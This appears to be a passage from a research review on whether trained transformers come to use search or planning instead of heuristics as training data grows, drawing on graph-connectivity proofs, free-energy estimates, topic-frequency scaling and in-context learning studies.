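Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* that a simplified transformer with L layers can decide whether two points in a graph are connected as long as no shortest route in the graph is longer than 3^L steps, which is 27 steps for three layers. Training on graphs within this limit pushes the network towards the exact algorithm, while training on graphs that exceed it pushes the network towards a heuristic that counts how many links each point has. The network learns whichever method is favoured by the majority of its training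 graphs. When Ye and colleagues removed the graphs that exceeded the limit, standard transformers learned the exact algorithm too.

The difficulty may therefore lie more in the training data than in the architecture. The shape of the graphs also matters. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) found near-perfect accuracy on grids but poor generalisation on sets of disconnected chains. In Ye and colleagues' theory, whether a model switches from the heuristic to search depends on the mix of training graphs, so training on ten times as many graphs with the same mix would not cause the switch.

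### Search inside the network and search written out

All the mechanisms above operate inside the network. A language model can also search by writing out options in a chain of thought, and developers can place a model inside a program that does the searching. These kinds of search are easy to confuse. Sandmann and colleagues found that Leela's full engine, given enough time for its hand-written search, solves the puzzles that its network gets wrong. Someone who saw only the engine's moves could not tell whether the network or the program had found them.

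The same ambiguity affects language-model agents. Current agents can finish long software tasks, but they might do so through internal search, a written plan, or sensible reactions to each error message in turn. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) tests some of these abilities separately. It finds that current models are noticeably better at choosing the next action from the latest observation than at planning several actions ahead while respecting constraints that matter only later, a difference that a single success rate can hide.

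A written plan isn't conclusive evidence of search inside the network either. According to *Internalizing the Future* (2026), agents trained on examples of written look-ahead learn to imitate its form without reliably learning to predict what will happen. An agent might list three options, describe an outcome for each and pick one, without the descriptions helping it choose. Conversely, a model whose individual steps are all heuristic could carry out a real search across thousands of tokens. Such a system could act as an optimizer and be just as worrying in practice, but it would not show that a search mechanism had replaced heuristics within the network.

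### Whether anyone has followed one mechanism as data grow

To test whether search takes over from heuristics as training data increases, researchers would have to train the same network on different amounts of data and measure how much each mechanism contributes to its output. No published study seems to have done this for search.

Bush and colleagues came closest, examining their Sokoban agent after every million moves for the first 50 million of its 250 million moves of training. As the agent's internal plans became easier to read, it also gained more from extra time to think. Planning therefore emerged early and made the agent better at the game, as one would expect if training favored planning for its accuracy. The study did not measure which heuristics the agent had used before it planned, or whether they disappeared.

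The language-model studies compare networks of different sizes, not networks trained on different amounts of data. Ma and Rui found that the rhyme became easier to read at the line break as Gemma-3 models grew from 1 to 27 billion parameters, and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning improved with size in Qwen-3. They suggest that a small model may lack room to learn planning for both articles and couplets, so it learns the one that reduces its loss more. A larger network has room for more mechanisms of every kind, so planning could appear with size without replacing any heuristics.

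## Whether the small-scale crossovers carry over to frontier pretraining

No published study has followed a search mechanism as training data grew, so forecasting a frontier run means extrapolating from either the free-energy formula or small transformers. The formula shows fairly clearly how much degeneracy can matter in a run of 3×10¹³ tokens.

### How small a loss gap cancels a gap in λ

The natural logarithm of 3×10¹³ tokens is about 31, so a difference of one million in λ changes the free energy by about 31 million nats, or about 10⁻⁶ nats per token over the whole run. A loss gap of that size is therefore enough to cancel a large difference in λ, equivalent to about two million extra weights that each need a precise value.

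In the earlier made-up example, the search module's λ was 2,000 lower than that of the 1,000 heuristics it replaced. At 30 trillion tokens, that advantage comes to 62,000 nats. Search would lose it by doing 5 nats worse on each of 12,400 tokens.

For a rare skill, however, a better mechanism lowers the loss only on the tokens that require the skill. The table is based on an assumed gap of 0.1 nats on those tokens.

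| Tokens that call for the skill | Number in the run | Total loss gap (nats) | Difference in λ that cancels it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 | 3 billion | 300 million | 9.7 million |
| One in a million | 30 million | 3 million | 97,000 |
| One in 100 million | 300,000 | 30,000 | 970 |
| One in 10 billion | 3,000 | 300 | 10 |

The last column probably understates the importance of loss. If only the 30 million relevant tokens constrain a mechanism, the logarithm in the second row is 17 instead of 31, and the difference in λ has to be about 174,000. The constant terms could also remove much of the complexity penalty at this scale, as they did in the uniform network. Small differences in loss therefore usually outweigh degeneracy, except for rare skills.

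This exception might help a general mechanism. If a network already has a route planner for common tasks, adapting it to a rare one might constrain only a few more weights, whereas a new heuristic would need its own. But the network would first have to learn the planner on the common tasks, where accuracy matters far more than λ.

A model may also never learn a rare skill. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They mixed in two artificial tasks, comparing two tokens by a hidden order and adding two tokens in modular arithmetic. The most frequent version had roughly a thousand examples in every batch, and the rarest had one example every ten batches. The models learned tasks in order of frequency, and only the larger models learned the rare ones.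 In modular addition, only the larger models went on to learn the general rule, and only when the task was frequent.

In another experiment, Huang and colleagues kept the total number of examples fixed but delivered them in bursts up to 100 batches apart. Longer gaps led to a higher loss on the task. The free-energy formula can't explain this, because the posterior doesn't depend on the order of the samples. They attribute it to forgetting, in which updates from ordinary text overwrite what a small model has just learned about a rare task. The gradient from ordinary text often overlapped with the direction that mattered for the comparison task in the 20-million-parameter model, but was almost perpendicular to it in the 1-billion-parameter model.

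### Extending the topic law to uneven data

Cagnetta and Christensen's law says that a network starts to specialise when the number of training tokens, NT, about equals the number of probabilities it has to learn, DK. The law assumes that all D topics are equally common, which is unrealistic for text. One can instead apply it to each topic separately, but nobody has tested this extrapolation at scale, and its inputs are guesses.

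Suppose there are 10⁹ topics, each with 10⁵ parameters to learn, and that a topic's frequency is proportional to 1/rank. For the frequencies to add up to one, the topic of rank r has to receive about

3×10¹³ / (21.3 r) ≈ 1.4×10¹² / r

tokens. The first 14 million topics then receive at least 10⁵ tokens each, enough to specialise. They make up only 1.4% of the topics but hold about 80% of the tokens. For the remaining topics, the network keeps the general solution. If all topics were equally common, each would receive 30,000 tokens and the network would not yet have specialised in any of them.

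| Training tokens | Topics with enough data | Share of topics | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×10¹² | 1.4 million | 0.14% | 69% |
| 3×10¹³ | 14 million | 1.4% | 80% |
| 3×10¹⁴ | 140 million | 14% | 91% |
| 2.1×10¹⁵ | 1 billion | 100% | 100% |

Ten times as much data moves the border to topics ten times rarer, but adds only about 11 percentage points to the share of tokens. The share of tokens also doesn't depend much on the guesses. If each topic needed five times as much data, the share of tokens would fall from 80% to 72% at a data size of 3×10¹³ tokens, while the share of topics would fall to 0.3%.

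Small experiments support treating each topic separately. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained transformers on data in which three common tasks made up 90% of the sequences and a varying number of rare tasks shared the rest. As the number of rare tasks grew, the networks relied less on recalling known tasks and more on a general method. This shift disappeared when the researchers kept the data per rare task fixed. Widening the networks only delayed the shift. Data per task therefore seems to matter more than capacity here, as the extrapolation assumes.

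The same network contained both methods, in nearly separate parts of its internal state. In a task about biased dice, removing the part used for recall eliminated all the benefit of context on common tasks but only 12% of it on unfamiliar ones. Removing the other part eliminated 96% of the benefit on unfamiliar tasks and 4% on common ones. A network trained on uneven data can therefore use stored knowledge for common tasks and a general method for unfamiliar ones.

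*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion from a model that picks the better of two predictors for each input, using stored knowledge where examples are plentiful and context where they are scarce. Transformers trained on common and rare classes behaved the same way. As the dataset grew, they stopped using context sooner for the common classes than for the rare ones. When the inputs were noisy enough to make stored knowledge unreliable, the transformers kept using context at every dataset size tested.

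In an earlier experiment, reported in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), both methods worked well in one network when class frequencies were roughly proportional to 1/rank, as word frequencies are in many languages. The network never memorised the rare classes.

### If new tasks keep appearing

A real corpus might not have a finite list of topics, even one a billion long. As *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, new words constantly enter a language. To represent this, suppose the list is endless and a topic's frequency is proportional to 1/rank^1.2. (With 1/rank exactly, the frequencies of an endless list would add up to infinity.) At 3×10¹³ tokens, the network would have enough data to specialise in about 2.8 million topics, and the others would hold 4.6% of the tokens. Ten times as much data would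 reduce this share to 3.1%, and a hundred times as much to 2.1%. The general solution would therefore remain useful at any amount of data, but for a slowly shrinking share of the text.

A developer can also keep adding topics to a finite list. If the billion topics and the 3×10¹³ tokens both grew tenfold, the share of topics with enough data would fall only from 1.4% to 1.3%.

In the endless list, the share of tokens without enough data falls as the sixth root of the amount of data, an exponent of about 0.17. Real language models improve at a similar rate. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) measured exponents close to this on two collections of text, but derived them from a different cause, the length of context that a model can use.

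Their argument starts from the fact that words further apart are less strongly correlated. If the correlation between tokens n positions apart falls as n^(−β), a model can detect it only once it exceeds the sampling noise, which falls as one over the square root of the number of training tokens P. The longest usable context therefore grows as P^(1/(2β)). If the uncertainty about the next token that a longer context could still remove falls as n^(−γ), the excess loss falls as

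P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of simple generated stories, the measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88 give a predicted exponent of 0.185. For WikiText, taken from Wikipedia, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Both predictions match the learning curves of trained transformers without being fitted to them. On TinyStories, ten times as much data makes the usable context about 3.7 times longer.

With ten times as much data, a network learning a fixed list of equally common topics should remove 90% of its excess loss, but the models trained on these two collections remove only about 28–35%. They are evidently still learning new things, though we can't tell from the curve alone whether these are rarer topics or longer patterns. Longer patterns could include arguments and plans. Search might help with these, but it would then spread because it predicts them better.

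Cagnetta and colleagues tested usable contexts of only a few tens of tokens. They leave open whether their account holds for trillions of training tokens and contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

### Differences between the toy tasks and text

Capacity limits a frontier model more than it limited most of the toy networks. The regression networks, for example, had far more parameters than numbers to store. In the uneven example, specialising in 14 million topics would require storing 1.4×10¹² numbers, more than the model's 10¹² parameters. If a tenth of the parameters were available and each stored one number, the model could specialise in a million topics, which contain about 68% of the tokens.

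Huang and colleagues analyse a simplified model with several regression tasks, in which a network with room for N features keeps the N most useful. A feature's utility is its task's frequency multiplied by how much of the answer the feature explains. This rule favours specialised knowledge of common topics, and it would keep a general mechanism if the mechanism were useful on enough rare ones. But a rare task can also end up with neither a good specialised solution nor a good general one, as in the smaller OLMo models.

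Shared structure could move the border a long way in the other direction. Cagnetta and Christensen draw their topics independently, so learning one reveals nothing about the others, but real topics share grammar, vocabulary and facts. If this reduced the parameters unique to each topic from 10⁵ to 1,000, all billion topics in the uneven example would have enough data at 3×10¹³ tokens. How much sharing helps is unclear. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) analyses artificial languages built from nested rules and finds that, in next-token prediction, a model can't deduce the rules behind rare features from more common ones.

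D is also hard to define for text. Arithmetic could count as one task, one task per operation or one task per sum. If each sum is a separate task, most long sums never recur, so a general method has the lower loss and more data does not favor replacing it.

Feder and Urbanke (2026) study a pure case of this situation in *Learning Source Structure*. They train transformers on sequences from random sources, drawing new parameters for every sequence, so the networks can learn only what the sources have in common. The ideal predictor uses the structure of the source family to infer each source's parameters from its sequence. It has the lowest possible expected loss on the training distribution, so the general solution is also the most accurate.

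In one of Feder and Urbanke's tasks, each of 16 symbols stands for a pair of hidden values that change independently, and the code linking symbols to pairs is different in every sequence. After 1,024 symbols, two-layer transformers had a loss about 0.14 bits per symbol higher than a predictor that knew the source exactly. A Bayesian predictor that ignored the hidden pairs did slightly better, at 0.124 bits above. Eight-layer transformers trained on four times as many sequences reached 0.040, close to the ideal predictor's 0.038. The transformers needed more layers and more training to find the hidden structure, and finding it lowered their loss. Feder and Urbanke did not measure λ, but the result looks more like a move to a complex, accurate solution than to a degenerate one.

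Even this general solution worked only for its family of sources. Feder and Urbanke scrambled the symbols at test time in a task with a fixed code. After 1,024 symbols, the transformer's loss was still 2.31 bits per symbol higher than that of a predictor that knew the source. The ideal predictor for the original family had almost exactly the same excess loss. They expect language models to show a similar lasting penalty on unfamiliar kinds of text, however long the prompt. They also expect models to stop matching the ideal predictor when pretraining data are not fresh draws from a stable class. A real corpus probably falls between their setting and a fixed list, since common topics recur constantly and rare ones hardly at all.

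### Whether counting or regression can stand in for search

Ridge regression and add-one counting are general, but neither is a general-purpose optimizer. Neither method generates possible actions and compares their consequences, and neither can take on a different goal. Ridge regression solves an optimization problem only in the narrow sense that it minimises an error.

The counting rule is also simple enough for a network to learn from very little data, but a planner might need far more. Suppose a planner adds one million to λ and improves predictions by 0.1 nats per token wherever the network uses it. If the logarithm counts only those tokens, the benefit exceeds the complexity penalty after about 190 million uses. In a run of 3×10¹³ tokens, the planner would have to help on about one token in 160,000. A planner that served many kinds of task could reach that total more easily than one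 that only planned routes. But it would still be adding complexity to gain accuracy, whereas in the toy experiments the general solution was the simpler one and came first.

A frontier model might not contain a clean version of either solution. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that just two predictors explain most of the behaviour in their settings, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect that the algorithms networks learn will often behave like ensembles of partial programs and heuristics. With many partial solutions available, a network could improve gradually without a noticeable crossover.

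Experiments on counting and regression also can't address the main safety worry about optimizers, which is that a network might competently pursue the wrong objective. Add-one counting can't go wrong this way because it has no objective separate from its predictions.

### How far to extrapolate

The best argument for extrapolating is that the small-scale pattern has a statistical cause which should not depend much on the size of the network. A method that works from context does better than storing a task until there are enough examples to estimate the task's details. Related effects appear in larger models. Chan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters, on eight questions about where particular people live. They then stated in the prompt that the person lived somewhere else. The original model always followed the prompt, but the fine-tuned one sometimes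 gave the memorised answer.

Yan and colleagues also examined 12 pretrained models with up to 8 billion parameters on word tasks such as translating into French or finding antonyms. With more examples in the prompt, the internal state for a familiar task approached a direction specific to that task. For unnatural variants of the same tasks, it stayed nearly perpendicular to the directions for all the familiar tasks, much as in the small transformers. Gemma-3-4B was an exception. The researchers did not intervene on the pretrained models, so this evidence is observational.

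The best argument against the crossovers carrying over is that the toy experiments fix the conditions that determine the outcome. They supply a known list of tasks and usually ensure that knowing the list gives the lowest possible loss. Text guarantees neither, and Feder and Urbanke's experiments show that the general solution can be the most accurate one when every source is new. The experiments are also much smaller than frontier runs. Huang and colleagues' largest run, the closest to frontier pretraining, used about 140 times fewer tokens and 250 times fewer parameters than a run with 3×10¹³ tokens and 10¹² parameters. Feder and Urbanke's largest model had only 26 million parameters.

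The argument for extrapolating the role of data per task is convincing. A frontier model probably relies more on stored knowledge where it has seen many similar examples and more on context where it has seen few. The argument against extrapolating predicted thresholds is also convincing, because nobody knows how many tasks a corpus contains or how many parameters each one needs. Changing one guess, the number of parameters unique to each topic, moved the share of topics with enough data from 1.4% to 100%. Neither argument gives a reason to expect that more data would make search replace equally accurate heuristics.
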